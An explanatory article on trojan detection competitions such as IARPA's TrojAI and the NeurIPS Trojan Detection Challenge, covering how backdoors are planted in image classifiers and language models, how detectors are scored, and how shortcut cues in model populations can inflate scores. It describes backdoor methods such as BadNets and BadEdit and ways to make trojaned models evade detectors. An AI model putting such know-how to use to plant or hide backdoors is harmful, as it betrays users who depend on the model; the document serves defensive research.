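# Dataset artifacts and shortcut cues in the model populations of trojan detection competitions

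## What does a trojan detection competition ask a detector to do?

In a trojan detection competition, the organizers train hundreds or thousands of neural networks and deliberately hide a malicious behaviour, called a trojan or backdoor, in about half of them. They ask entrants for programs that can tell these networks from the rest, which are called clean models. A trojan appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a pattern, word or condition that the attacker chose beforehand. A network computes its output from its weights, a long list of numbers that a training procedure adjusts using example data. A person who reads the weights learns almost nothing about what the network will do.

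### The sticker on the stop sign

The standard example comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which trained a network to find and classify US road signs. The training set included extra copies of stop-sign photographs, with a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note added to each sign and the label changed to speed limit. The network's accuracy on ordinary photographs averaged 89.3%, close to the 90.0% of a network trained without the altered copies. But it classified 90.3% of the stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. This percentage is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which a trojaned model produces the output the attacker intended.

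Suppose a company buys this network, tests it on its own photographs, and accepts it because it classifies about nine signs in ten correctly. None of those photographs shows a stop sign with a yellow square, because an attacker wants a trigger that is rare in normal use. *TrojAI*, from IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, lists this rarity as a condition for any effective attack. The company probably can't audit the training data either. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) note that many organizations get their models from vendors or public repositories, or adapt a published model to a new purpose, and see little or nothing of the original training. Adapting a model does not reliably remove a trojan. When Gu and colleagues retrained part of their US network on Swedish signs, it classified 74.9% of plain signs correctly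 but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger.

What the buyer does have is the finished model, so that is what a trojan detector examines.

### The format

TrojAI, IARPA's contest, used a simple version of the format in its first round in 2020, with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) running the tests. Entrants downloaded 1,000 trained image classifiers. According to NIST's *image-classification-jun2020*, each came with sample pictures and a file containing a single digit that marked it as poisoned or not. The networks sorted invented traffic signs into five classes with better than 99% accuracy, and the triggers were single-colour polygons on the sign. Entrants use these labelled models as a training set to build a detector, a program that takes in one network and returns the probability, between 0 and 1, that it carries a trojan. The detector doesn't have to produce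 the trigger or give any other evidence.

Detectors were scored on a test set of 100 further models that the entrants never saw. Teams uploaded their detectors as self-contained software packages, NIST ran them on machines cut off from the internet, and the results appeared on a public leaderboard. Reese and colleagues didn't send out the test models because they wanted detection to be automatic, and a team that had the models could have done part of the task by inspecting them manually.

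Teams could resubmit about every twelve hours, so they could tune their detectors to the test set by trial and error. The holdout set, another 100 hidden models in the first round, was meant to detect this. NIST took four teams that had met the round's target and re-ran their detectors on the holdout set. Two met the target again, which NIST interpreted in *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) as a sign that the entrants had not collectively overfitted the test set.

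IARPA announced TrojAI in 2019, started it in 2020 and published its final report in January 2026. It paid several research teams to take part and let outsiders submit too. Each round had its own task, leaderboard and model population, meaning the whole set of clean and trojaned models that the organizers generated for it. Over the life of the program they released 19,264 models, about half of them trojaned, ranging from networks of a few small layers to language models with up to 9 billion parameters. Reese and colleagues list 27 datasets, two of them for removing trojans rather than detecting them:

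| Kind of model | Datasets | Models | Example of a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | 6 | 6,882 | judging whether a review is positive |
| Image classification | 6 | 6,790 | naming a traffic sign |
| Cybersecurity | 6 | 2,568 | spotting malware in PDF files |
| Reinforcement learning | 4 | 1,912 | crossing a grid without stepping in lava |
| Object detection | 2 | 918 | drawing boxes around objects in a photograph |
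| Large language models | 3 | 194 | following written instructions |

The organizers shrank the training sets as the program went on, from 1,000 models in the first round to 12 in a language-model round in April 2024, because they wanted detectors that would work from very few examples.

The other competition is the Trojan Detection Challenge, held in 2022 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) report in *The Trojan Detection Challenge* that 193 teams joined and 70 made submissions. For the detection track, the organizers trained 3,000 image classifiers, half of them trojaned, and divided them evenly into training, validation and test sets. Some triggers were small patches of random pixels, and others were random patterns blended over the whole image. Here entrants ran their detectors on their own machines and submitted predictions, at most five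 times in the test phase, according to the contest's web page, CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge*. In other tracks, entrants had to name the class that a trojan steers inputs towards, mark where the trigger sits, or build trojans that existing detectors would miss. For a final round, the organizers used one of the best methods from that last track to make 500 trojaned networks, mixed them with 500 clean ones, and invited entrants to run their detectors again.

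### Two ways to keep score

In an example with four models, A and B carry trojans, and C and D are clean. A detector assigns trojan probabilities of 0.9 to A, 0.4 to B, 0.6 to C and 0.1 to D.

AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that the detector scores a random trojaned model above a random clean one, with a tie counting as half. Pairing each trojaned model here with each clean one gives four pairs. A outscores both C and D, while B outscores only D, so the detector ranks three of the four pairs correctly and its AUC is 0.75. A perfect detector gets 1.0. Guessing gets 0.5, as does giving every model the same score.

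Cross-entropy depends on the probabilities themselves, not just their order. The loss on one model is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the detector gave to the true answer, and cross-entropy is the average loss over all the models. If y is 1 for a trojaned model and 0 for a clean one, and p is the detector's output, the loss on one model is −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]. The true answers in the example got probabilities of 0.9, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9, so the cross-entropy is (0.105 + 0.916 + 0.916 + 0.105) / 4, or about 0.51. Lower is better. An uninformative detector that always answers 0.5 has a cross-entropy of −ln 0.5, or about 0.693.

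To complete TrojAI's first round, a team needed a cross-entropy loss below 0.3465. NIST announced the threshold without explaining it, but it is half of 0.693, the loss of a detector that gives every model a 0.5 probability of being trojaned. A detector that always gave the true answer a probability of about 0.71 would have a loss of about 0.3465.

The two measures can disagree badly. If all four scores in the example are halved, to 0.45, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.05, their order doesn't change, so the AUC is still 0.75, but the cross-entropy rises to 0.70, slightly worse than scoring every model 0.5. Reese and colleagues describe a milder form of this in the early rounds. Detectors often landed on the right side of 0.5, but their probabilities were poorly calibrated, meaning that a score of 0.8, say, did not correspond to about an 80% chance that the model was trojaned. Cross-entropy also penalized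 confident mistakes heavily. A clean model scored at 0.99 has a loss of 4.6, and one scored at exactly 1 has an infinite loss. Teams put a lot of work into adjusting their probabilities and learned to clip the extreme ones, but this didn't make them better at finding trojans. The program eventually made AUC its main measure.

The NeurIPS challenge also ranked detectors by AUC. The winner of the detection track reached 0.9998, compared with 0.737 for the organizers' best baseline detector, and two teams scored a perfect 1.0 in the final round.

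### Two ways to look for a trojan

Most detectors use either weight analysis or trigger inversion. Weight analysis examines a model's parameters without running the model. Typically, the detector computes statistics for each layer, such as the mean or the largest weight, and a classifier learns from the labelled training set which values are associated with trojans. Trigger inversion runs the model and searches for an input pattern that makes it misbehave. If one small patch reliably makes the model read stop signs as speed-limit signs, the model probably has a trojan. Reese and colleagues rate weight analysis as fast and strongest on small models, and trigger inversion as slower but arguably more successful in the program's rounds, especially as models grew. Trigger inversion can raise false alarms, because a small patch may also fool a badly trained network that has no trojan.

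The approaches also differ in how much they depend on the organizers' labelled models. Inversion methods typically need no training set of networks, although Mazeika and colleagues note that tuning helps them. A weight-analysis classifier has to learn to recognize trojans from labelled examples, and it will use whatever separates the trojaned networks from the clean ones.

### Shortcut cues

Language researchers had already met this problem. In natural language inference, a program reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The large datasets for this task came from crowd workers, who saw a first sentence and wrote a second one for each label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier that saw only the second sentence. It got 67% right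 on one of the main datasets, where always choosing the most common label gets 34%, even though the label describes how the two sentences relate. The classifier had picked up on the workers' habits, such as using words like "no" and "nobody" when asked for a contradiction.

Gururangan and colleagues called such patterns annotation artifacts. They then tested three strong programs, which read both sentences, on the examples that the one-sentence classifier had got wrong. The best program's accuracy fell from 86.5% to 72.7%, so it had learned something about inference, but less than its overall score suggested. The fault lay in how the examples were distributed across the labels, not in any single example, so someone checking them one at a time would not have found it.

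Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, group this with similar cases from other fields. They define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks and fail under more demanding conditions. In one case, a network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognize the hospital, in part from a metal token visible on the scan, and some hospitals had more pneumonia than others. An ordinary test set, with scans from the same hospitals as the training set, can't reveal this problem because the token predicts the disease in both sets, so a network that relies on the token scores about as well as one that relies on the lungs.

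In a trojan competition, a shortcut cue is any feature that predicts the label "trojaned" in a population without being part of the trojan's mechanism. For example, if the organizers trained their trojaned models for longer than their clean ones, and longer training left larger weights, a detector could score well by measuring the size of the weights. Some cues would come from the way the organizers made or packaged the models, and others from side effects of poisoning. So far, it is only an inference from what happened with sentences and X-rays that detectors exploit such cues, but the competition format offers little protection if they do. TrojAI's holdout set catches a detector that has overfitted the test set, but the organizers split the training, test and holdout models from one population, so a cue in one set is likely to be in all of them. NIST's *Results* warns that leaderboard scores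 are valid only for the dataset behind them and do not indicate the general quality of a detector.

Each example here is a whole trained model made by the organizers, whereas the hospitals and patients in the earlier cases exist whether or not anyone builds a dataset. The organizers had little choice, since there is no collection of trojaned models from actual attacks to test on. Reese and colleagues report that trials of the program's detectors on models from public repositories found no coordinated attack. Any systematic difference between the clean and trojaned models therefore comes from the organizers' procedure. This is partly an advantage, because they can record the training settings and try to match them across the two groups, as both competitions did to some extent.

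The label "trojaned" records what the organizers meant to do to a model, which may differ from what they did. NIST later found that a software bug in TrojAI's first round had left four training models and two test models labelled as poisoned with no trigger in them. A detector that called those two test models trojaned would have been scored as correct, even though there was no trigger to find.

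## How can clean and trojaned models differ for reasons other than the trojan?

Competition organizers use scripts to make their models in bulk. *The TrojAI Software Framework* (Karra, Ashcraft and Fendley, 2020) describes open-source tools for this. The user chooses how to poison the data, which architecture (arrangement of layers) to use, how to train the networks and how many to make. The tools then build the data, train the networks and measure how each one performs with and without the trigger. For a clean model, the user leaves out the poisoning and, ideally, changes nothing else. But there are many steps between the configuration and the finished model file, and any of them can introduce another difference between the clean and trojaned models.

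### Leaks, by-products and the trojan itself

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves a model's weights. If the organizers train their trojaned models with a learning rate of 0.001 and their clean ones with 0.0001, the difference is a pipeline leak, because it comes from how they made the models and has no causal link to poisoning. A detector that relied on it would be useless on models that someone else had trained.

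Some differences are by-products of poisoning, which tends to cause them even though the trojan doesn't need them. Reese and colleagues found one when they put trojans into language models by fine-tuning (training an existing model further). One trigger was the phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer". The model had seen the phrase so often in the poisoned data that it filled in the last two words whenever a prompt ended in "mercury". The trojan only required the model to react to the phrase, but the model's tendency to complete it made the trojan very easy to detect, and the organizers had to find a better way to build triggers.

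The trojan's own mechanism is whatever in the weights makes the network respond to the trigger, and every trojaned network has one. In Gu and colleagues' stop-sign network, the mechanism includes whatever detects the yellow square and changes the output to "speed limit".

The three differ in what would remove them. If the organizers remade their models in pairs, with the same settings and random seed, so that only the poisoned examples differed within a pair, any pipeline leak would disappear, but by-products and the mechanism would remain. An attacker could in principle remove a by-product, but not the mechanism, and still have a working trojan.

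By-products of inserting a trojan are harder to judge than pipeline leaks, which are clearly faults in the test, or the trojan's mechanism, which is clearly what the test is meant to be about. A real attacker may or may not leave by-products such as reduced accuracy. The trojaned stop-sign network was slightly less accurate on ordinary photographs than the clean one. A careless attacker might leave a much bigger gap, which would be useful to detect, but a careful one would keep training, or start again, until the gap was gone. Low accuracy also has causes unrelated to trojans. Reese and colleagues call accuracy and misclassification rates significant confounders, and false alarms, often from ordinary misclassification, were a major problem throughout the program.

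Longer training is an equally ambiguous sign of a trojan. An attacker who fine-tunes a public model on poisoned data trains it for longer than the original, but attackers can also edit the weights directly. Reese and colleagues describe one such method, BadEdit, which needs only 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts. It often reaches attack success rates near 100%, with a negligible loss of accuracy. A detector that had learned to associate trojans with long training would probably miss models edited this way.

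Attackers can also deliberately suppress the by-products of inserting a trojan, as the NeurIPS organizers did when they made their own trojaned networks. According to the Trojan Detection Challenge's *Tracks*, they started each network from a clean network's weights, penalized it during training for differing from clean networks, and trained it to respond only to its own trigger. Standard detectors did substantially worse on these networks, which suggests that the detectors had relied partly on features that a trojan doesn't need.

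### From the configuration to the trained network

Clean and trojaned models can differ in a feature that the organizers vary if it is not balanced between the two groups. In TrojAI's first round, NIST varied the architecture, the trigger size and the share of images poisoned. Only the architecture also applies to clean models, so it was the only one of the three that could have been unbalanced. The second round had more room for imbalance. NIST's *image-classification-aug2020* lists models with 5 to 25 classes and more than twenty architectures, compared with five classes and three architectures in the first round. A detector can read both features without analyzing the weights, since the last layer normally has one output per class and the architecture is visible in the model file.

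In that round, NIST controlled the number of classes but recorded the architecture without controlling it. If it drew architectures at random, about 50 of the 1,104 training models would have had each one, and chance alone would typically make the share of trojaned models within an architecture differ from half by about 7 percentage points.

Starting weights affect how easily a detector can find differences between clean and trojaned models. Reese and colleagues trained models from scratch where they could, each from its own random seed, so even two models with identical settings ended up with very different weights. This was too expensive for large language models, so they fine-tuned public reference models instead. Fine-tuning changes the weights only a little, and a detector can subtract the reference model's weights to isolate the change. That makes a trojan easier to detect, but it should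 also expose unintended differences in how the clean and trojaned models were trained. If one group had a higher learning rate, its weights would probably have moved further from the shared starting point, and there would be much less random variation to obscure the difference.

The NeurIPS organizers' method also introduced a difference at this step, because they made their trojaned networks by putting clean networks through a second stage of training. This extra training is documented. Detectors may have exploited the difference it made, but the penalties for departing from clean networks should have made that difference harder to see.

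When the organizers build the training data for a trojaned model, they can either replace clean examples with triggered ones or, like Gu and colleagues, add triggered copies. Adding copies gives the trojaned models more training. If a clean model learns from 10,000 examples with a batch size of 32, the training procedure adjusts the weights after every 32 examples, and one epoch, or pass through the data, takes 313 adjustments. With 5% more examples, it takes 329. An attacker could choose either method, so the extra adjustments are a by-product of poisoning and not part of the trojan.

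Clean models might also differ from trojaned ones because their training data contained nothing like a trigger. In TrojAI's ninth round, described in NIST's *nlp-summary-jan2022*, the organizers inserted trigger phrases into the training text of some clean models too, without changing the correct answers. Evidence that a model had been trained on an odd phrase therefore did not prove that it was trojaned.

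Different software versions can accidentally produce different training data. For the same round, NIST warned that a widely used copy of the question-answering dataset might contain a preprocessing error, which the distributor had fixed, though perhaps without releasing the fix yet. If organizers trained their clean models before a fix like this and their trojaned models after it, the two groups would have learned from slightly different data. An update to the training software between the two batches could have a similar effect, but both leaks are only possibilities.

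Clean and trojaned models can also differ in their training settings. NIST's *image-classification-dec2020* describes a round that added adversarial training, in which the network trains on inputs altered to fool it. NIST used two algorithms, three strengths of alteration and two proportions of altered batches. One of the algorithms also had four different numbers of steps, which makes 30 combinations in all. Each setting that varies is another way the two groups can differ. In a later round on malicious PDF files, Reese and colleagues trained all the final models for 30 iterations at a learning rate of 0.01, so neither setting could be a cue. However, sharing settings makes the population less varied than the models a buyer would encounter.

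Training length can differ even when the organizers apply one rule to every model. With early stopping, training ends once the network stops improving on held-out data, so the number of epochs varies from model to model. Karra and colleagues trained 2,160 small networks to classify handwritten digits, all trojaned to classify a 4 with a trigger as a 5, and stopped training according to performance on clean data. Networks with a batch size of 16 trained for 14.1 epochs on average, those with 32 for 15.7, and those with 64 for 17.9. So if batch size differed between the clean and trojaned models, training length would probably differ too.

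Karra and colleagues found that the trigger's position and rotation made no difference to the number of training epochs. But they had no clean networks to compare with, so their experiment doesn't show whether poisoning itself prolongs training. It plausibly would if the organizers kept training until the network had also learned the triggered examples.

### Which models the organizers release

Organizers test each trained model before deciding whether to release it. NIST's *nlp-sentiment-classification-mar2021* gives the criteria for a round in which models judged whether reviews were positive. Every model had to classify at least 80% of ordinary reviews correctly. Trojaned models also had to give the attacker's answer on at least 95% of reviews containing the trigger, a requirement that didn't apply to clean models because they have no trigger.

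If poisoning lowers accuracy, a minimum accuracy requirement limits the gap between clean and trojaned models by excluding the worst-affected trojaned models. In the first image round, every model was more than 99% accurate, so the average accuracy of the two groups could differ by less than one percentage point. A threshold of 80% would allow a gap of up to 20 points.

The attack-success requirement can create a difference between clean and trojaned models where there was none. Suppose the organizers train 1,000 trojaned models and a set of clean models, using a high learning rate for half of each group and a low one for the rest. The trojan works well enough in 90% of the trojaned models with the high rate but only 60% of those with the low rate, so 450 and 300 models pass. Now 60% of the released trojaned models have a high learning rate, while the share among the clean models, which skip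 this test, is still 50%. A high learning rate therefore predicts a trojan.

It is unclear whether this cue counts as a pipeline leak. It comes from the organizers' release rule, but a real attacker would also discard a model whose trojan didn't work. If attackers chose from the same range of learning rates, the models they kept would be skewed in the same direction.

There is good evidence that a trojan's success depends on how the organizers make it. Karra and colleagues made 15 networks with each combination of settings and counted how many reached 95% accuracy both with and without the trigger. When one of their triggers, an upside-down lambda, appeared at varying positions in the image, 13 to 15 networks passed with 5% of the relevant data poisoned, but only about two passed with 50% poisoned. When the trigger stayed in one place, at least 11 passed at every level of poisoning. Trigger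 placement and poisoning level are properties of the attack, which clean models don't have, so a filter on them would not by itself unbalance a setting that clean and trojaned models share.

The ninth round shows how an accuracy requirement could have changed the mix of architectures in only one group. NIST originally wanted trojaned models to score at least 0.95 on triggered text, using F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. Some sentiment triggers could not reach this level, such as a trigger that works only in one part of the text in models built on the DistilBERT architecture, so NIST lowered the requirement for sentiment models to 0.9. Under the original requirement, trojaned models with this combination would have dropped out while clean DistilBERT models stayed in. NIST also lowered the requirement on ordinary text for question-answering models, from 0.8 to 0.73 for one architecture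 and 0.68 for another, because neither could reach 0.8. Keeping that threshold would have removed both architectures from the clean and trojaned groups alike.

The organizers left out more models than they released. Reese and colleagues count 28,235 leftover models from ten datasets, compared with 19,264 released in the whole program. More than half of the leftovers, 15,464, came from the March 2021 sentiment round, which released 2,664. These are the six rounds with the most leftovers:

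| Round | Released | Left over | Share released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, March 2021 | 2,664 | 15,464 | 15% |
| Android malware, November 2023 | 360 | 5,469 | 6% |
| Sentiment, April 2021 | 1,008 | 2,106 | 32% |
| Image classification, February 2021 | 1,583 | 1,835 | 46% |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 486 | 1,119 | 30% |
| Image classification, December 2020 | 1,584 | 867 | 65% |

These numbers measure how much room there was for selection, but they don't establish that selection biased the released populations. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2025), the public record of the leftover models, gives several reasons for leaving models out. Some were extras, some failed on accuracy or attack success, and others had other problems. It doesn't give a count for each reason. A surplus can even help, because organizers with many spare models can choose groups that match.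 The claim of selection bias is therefore an inference from the release criteria, not a documented finding. Researchers could test it with the metadata NIST published for the leftover models, by comparing the settings of trojaned models that failed on attack success with those of the trojaned models NIST released.

### Packaging

Finally, the organizers put each model in a folder with other files. According to NIST, the folder in the second image round's training set included a picture of the trigger if the model had a polygon trigger. From the third round on, trojaned models could also come with a folder of triggered examples. NIST's file list for the March 2021 sentiment round includes a training log, statistics for every epoch and the name of the computer that trained the model.

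A trigger picture stored in a model's folder doesn't matter in a training set, where the folder also contains the model's label. In a hidden test set it could be a serious leak, because a detector could look for the picture without loading the network. A file that every model has could also reveal the label, for example if it recorded which computer trained the model and the organizers had trained all the trojaned models on one computer and all the clean ones on another. For TrojAI, such leaks are only a possibility, because the file lists describe the public training data and NIST controlled what detectors could see on its own machines.

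A packaging mistake in the March 2021 round left some nominally clean models with a trigger. The NeurIPS organizers withdrew the first release of their data in July 2022. *Trojan Detection Challenge Datasets* (2022), the record for that release, mentions a loophole in the detection track's validation set but doesn't explain it, so the loophole may or may not have been a cue that separated clean networks from trojaned ones. A co-organizer announced a replacement set on CodaLab and told entrants that results might change slightly because the new networks had different initial weights and random seeds.

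### How much a weak cue is worth

Most of these differences, if they exist, would be small. The following example uses invented numbers and assumes that a detector can somehow infer a model's training settings from its weights.

Suppose that 60% of the trojaned models and 40% of the clean ones were trained with a high learning rate. A detector that labels exactly the models with a high learning rate as trojaned correctly classifies 60% of the trojaned models and 60% of the clean ones, so its accuracy is 60%.

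The AUC is the probability that the detector ranks a random trojaned model above a random clean one, with ties counting as half. The trojaned model has the high rate and the clean one the low rate in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of pairs, which the detector ranks correctly. The two models have the same rate in (0.6 × 0.4) + (0.4 × 0.6) = 48% of pairs, which are ties. The AUC is therefore 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.60.

Such a cue barely lowers a detector's cross-entropy. If the detector assigns a trojan probability of 0.6 to models trained with a high learning rate and 0.4 to those trained with a low one, its loss is 0.673, compared with 0.693 for always assigning 0.5.

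A detector can still gain accuracy by combining weak cues. Suppose that the batch size and the number of epochs are also split 60/40, that the three settings vary independently within each group, and that the detector takes a majority vote. All three cues are right for 0.6³ = 21.6% of models, and exactly two are right for 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 43.2%, so the vote is right for 64.8%. With five such cues it would be right for 68.3%, and with eleven, about 75%. Real settings are unlikely to be fully independent, and cues that overlap add less.

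A 60/40 split can raise or lower the score on the hidden models, depending on where it came from. It may be an accident of the training set. The April 2021 sentiment round had 48 training models and 480 test models. If organizers toss a coin to give each of 48 models a high or low learning rate, the 24 trojaned and 24 clean models will differ by 20 percentage points or more about one time in five. With a dozen such settings, two or three gaps of this size would be normal. In a training set of 1,000, like that of the first round, a gap that large would almost never happen by chance. Smaller training sets therefore expose a detector to more accidental cues.

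Suppose a detector takes a majority vote of three independent signs. One reflects the trojan itself and is right for 60% of models in any set. The other two are the learning rate and the batch size, which by accident are each right for 60% of the training models. The vote is right for 64.8% of the training models, which is better than the genuine sign alone, so the detector keeps all three. On the test models, the two settings are each right only half the time. Both are right for 25% of models, and the vote is then correct regardless of the genuine sign. Exactly one is right for 50%, and the genuine sign then decides the vote and is correct in 60% of cases. Both are wrong for the remaining 25%, and so is the vote. The accuracy is 25% + 30% = 55%, which is worse than the 60% from the genuine sign alone.

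If the organizers' procedure caused the split, the test models will have it too. NIST says the second round's test models, for example, came from an identical generating distribution. The vote would then also be right 64.8% of the time on the test set, and this detector would rank higher on the leaderboard than one that used only the genuine sign.

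## Can a model's training settings be read from its weights?

A detector that examines only weights can exploit a difference in learning rate if the learning rate leaves a trace in them. This was an assumption in the 60/40 example above. Since 2020, several groups have tested it by training thousands of networks with known settings and trying to infer those settings from the weights.

### How settings leave a trace

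In the simplest form of training, each step replaces a weight w with (1 − ηλ)w − ηg, where η is the learning rate and g is the gradient of the loss on the current examples. The weight decay, λ, pulls every weight slightly towards zero. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.01, a weight whose gradient stays at zero keeps 90% of its size after 10,000 steps. With a learning rate ten times as high, it keeps only 37%.

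Gradient updates move the weights away from their starting values. If successive gradients were unrelated, a layer's distance from its starting values would grow in proportion to the learning rate and the square root of the number of steps, so training four times as long would move it about twice as far.

Gradient steps increase a layer's norm and weight decay reduces it, until the two effects balance. The norm, ‖w‖, is the square root of the sum of the layer's squared weights. With learning rate η, weight decay λ and gradient g, each step adds roughly η²‖g‖² to the squared norm, while decay removes roughly 2ηλ‖w‖². The two are equal when ‖w‖² = η‖g‖²/(2λ). This is only a rough guide, because real gradients are correlated and vary in size. But it suggests why the norm is ambiguous evidence of the training settings, since doubling both the learning rate and the weight decay leaves the balance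 unchanged.

A layer's spectrum is the list of its weight matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches inputs in different directions. The spectrum contains more detail than the layer's norm, whose square is the sum of the squared singular values. The singular values of a large random matrix fall within a predictable band. Training strengthens the directions that are useful for the task, and some singular values move out of the band, typically further with larger steps or longer training.

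Norms and spectra are also easier to compare between networks than raw weights, because the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. If two neurons in a layer are swapped along with their incoming and outgoing connections, the network computes the same function, but its weights are listed in a different order. In symbols, W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) = (W₂Pᵀ)σ(PW₁x + Pb₁), where P is the matrix that reorders the neurons and σ is the function each neuron applies to its input. A network with three layers of 16 interchangeable filters has (16!)³, or about 9 × 10³⁹, equivalent orderings. The mean, variance, percentiles, norm and singular values of each layer's weights are the same in all of them.

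Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* that multiplying the weights that feed into a batch normalization layer by a positive constant doesn't change the layer's output, because the layer rescales its inputs. The multiplication does change the norm of the weights, so two groups of models can differ in their weight statistics without differing in behaviour. A pipeline leak could produce this kind of difference.

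### The first experiments

Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020), in *Classifying the classifier*, trained 16,000 small image classifiers, each with randomly chosen settings. Their main test used networks that shared one architecture with 92,868 weights. After discarding those that failed to learn, they had 1,758 networks for training their predictors and 880 for testing them. They computed statistics such as the mean, variance and percentiles for each kind of weight in each layer, which gave 480 numbers per network.

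A deep network given all the weights predicted five of the six properties fairly accurately, but not batch size. A simple linear classifier using the 480 statistics came close to the deep network on the dataset, the activation function (σ above) and the optimizer, which is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. The classifier identified the optimizer mostly from the convolutional layers' biases, the constants added to neurons' inputs. Predictors also did well with only 5,000 consecutive weights, about 5% of a typical network, so traces of the training settings were widespread.

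Accuracy matters here too, because lower accuracy can be a by-product of poisoning. In *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020) trained 120,000 networks, 30,000 on each of four image datasets. Each network had 4,970 weights, and the researchers summarized each network in 56 numbers: seven statistics for the weights and seven for the biases in each of four layers. From these numbers, a predictor built from decision trees explained 98.4% to 99.3% of the variation in accuracy (an R² of 0.984 to 0.993), without running the networks on any images. Predicting accuracy from the training settings instead gave a lower R², 0.918 to 0.935.

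Those scores probably overstate what a detector could do in a competition, where the networks may vary less. The accuracy of the networks trained on one dataset ranged from about 10%, the level of random guessing, to 56%. In TrojAI's first round, accuracy varied by less than one percentage point. However, the predictors worked to some extent outside their own population. When Unterthiner and colleagues applied a predictor from one dataset to networks trained on another, its ranking of the networks had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.80 with the true ranking, where 1 is perfect and 0 is random.

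Schürholt, Kostadinov and Borth (2021), in *Hyper-Representations*, used the same networks to predict individual settings. They compared layer statistics with a learned summary, for which a neural network compresses the weights into a short list of numbers. The ranges below cover the four datasets:

| Property | Measure | Layer statistics | Learned summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | R² | 0.79–0.83 | 0.91–0.96 |
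| Epochs of training so far | R² | 0.30–0.38 | 0.50–0.53 |
| Learning rate | R² | 0.32–0.36 | 0.37–0.49 |
| Weight decay (L2 penalty) | R² | 0.14–0.17 | 0.20–0.28 |
| Activation function | Share correct | 79–82% | 87–90% |
| Method of setting the starting weights | Share correct | 72–77% | 81–87% |
| Optimizer | Share correct | 65–68% | 66–73% |

The settings that seem most likely to differ between clean and trojaned models in a competition, such as learning rate and training length, were harder to predict from the weights than the activation function. An R² of 0.34 for the learning rate means that the typical error is only about 19% smaller than if one always guessed the average. Several other settings also varied across these networks, which made the learning rate harder to predict. In a separate set of tiny networks with three possible learning rates and fewer other differences, layer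 statistics predicted the learning rate with an R² of 0.53. Prediction would be easier still in a competition where all the clean models had one learning rate and all the trojaned models had another.

Starting weights also matter. Schürholt and colleagues found that properties were harder to predict from weights when the networks started from different random seeds, and they warned that a single shared seed might create shortcuts. TrojAI's large language models, which have common reference models, are closer to the shared-seed case than are the models its organizers trained from scratch.

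Unterthiner and colleagues worried about a related shortcut in predicting networks' accuracy. Earlier researchers had trained several networks with identical settings but different seeds, then split them between the training and test sets. A predictor could then do well by identifying a test network's settings and predicting the accuracy of the training networks that shared them. To avoid this, Unterthiner and colleagues used each combination of settings only once.

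Clemens (2021), in *MLDS*, looked for traces of training data rather than training settings. Volunteers' home computers trained 41,000 small networks to imitate five simple machines, and another 41,000 to imitate the same machines with a backdoor that inverted the next three outputs after a certain sequence of three commands. With 1,000 networks per machine, the best classifiers identified which machine a network imitated almost every time. They also told backdoored networks from normal ones with 99% to 100% accuracy for three of the machines, but with only 71% accuracy for the fourth and 55% for the fifth, which is barely better than guessing.

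This is evidence that a small change in the training data is sometimes visible in the weights. But the classifiers may have detected extra training instead of the backdoor. Volunteers' computers trained each network until its error fell below a fixed threshold, and the backdoored networks may have needed more training to reach it.

### What researchers can recover now

Later work on learning from weights includes language models. In *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models*, Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) trained 4,000 small language models on Shakespeare and fine-tuned half of them on Wikipedia. They fine-tuned a random selection of each model's weight matrices using LoRA, which adds the product of two much thinner matrices to a weight matrix. Their detector represents a model as a graph of connected neurons, so reordering the neurons doesn't affect its output.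 It separated the fine-tuned models from the rest with an AUC of 0.956, and a variant identified which weights the fine-tuning had changed, with an AUC of 0.993.

The simpler methods in that experiment, networks that read the weights as one long list or as an unordered collection, reached AUCs of only 0.58 to 0.62. Statistics that are unaffected by reordering can thus still miss a trace, because pooling all the weights discards the information about which neurons they connect. The experiment didn't include per-layer statistics or spectra, and a LoRA update might well show up in the spectra.

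As in the NeurIPS challenge, only half the models had gone through a second stage of training. Wolanowsky and colleagues, unlike the NeurIPS organizers, did not try to hide this difference.

A language model's weights also reflect its training data. Wolanowsky and colleagues studied another set of small models, trained on varying mixtures of Shakespeare, children's stories and Wikipedia, and estimated each source's share to within about 12 percentage points on average, compared with about 20 for the simpler methods. *WARP* (2026) describes a way to recover the mixture of subjects in a model's fine-tuning data from its released weights, and the estimates stay accurate whether training stopped early or ran too long. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) looks for data that would have nearly the same effect as the original fine-tuning data, but its method requires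 the starting weights and knowledge of the optimizer. Competition entrants would often have the starting weights, since the reference models are public.

Wolanowsky and colleagues used models with at most 5 million parameters, while TrojAI's models have as many as 9 billion. They also didn't try to predict learning rate or weight decay, so how well those two settings can be read from a competition's large language models still has to be inferred.

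### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Models built for research can be easier to read than ordinary ones. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) examined 33 language models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, that researchers had each fine-tuned to have one unusual property. Some were trained on false facts about baking cakes, for example, and others on risky financial advice.

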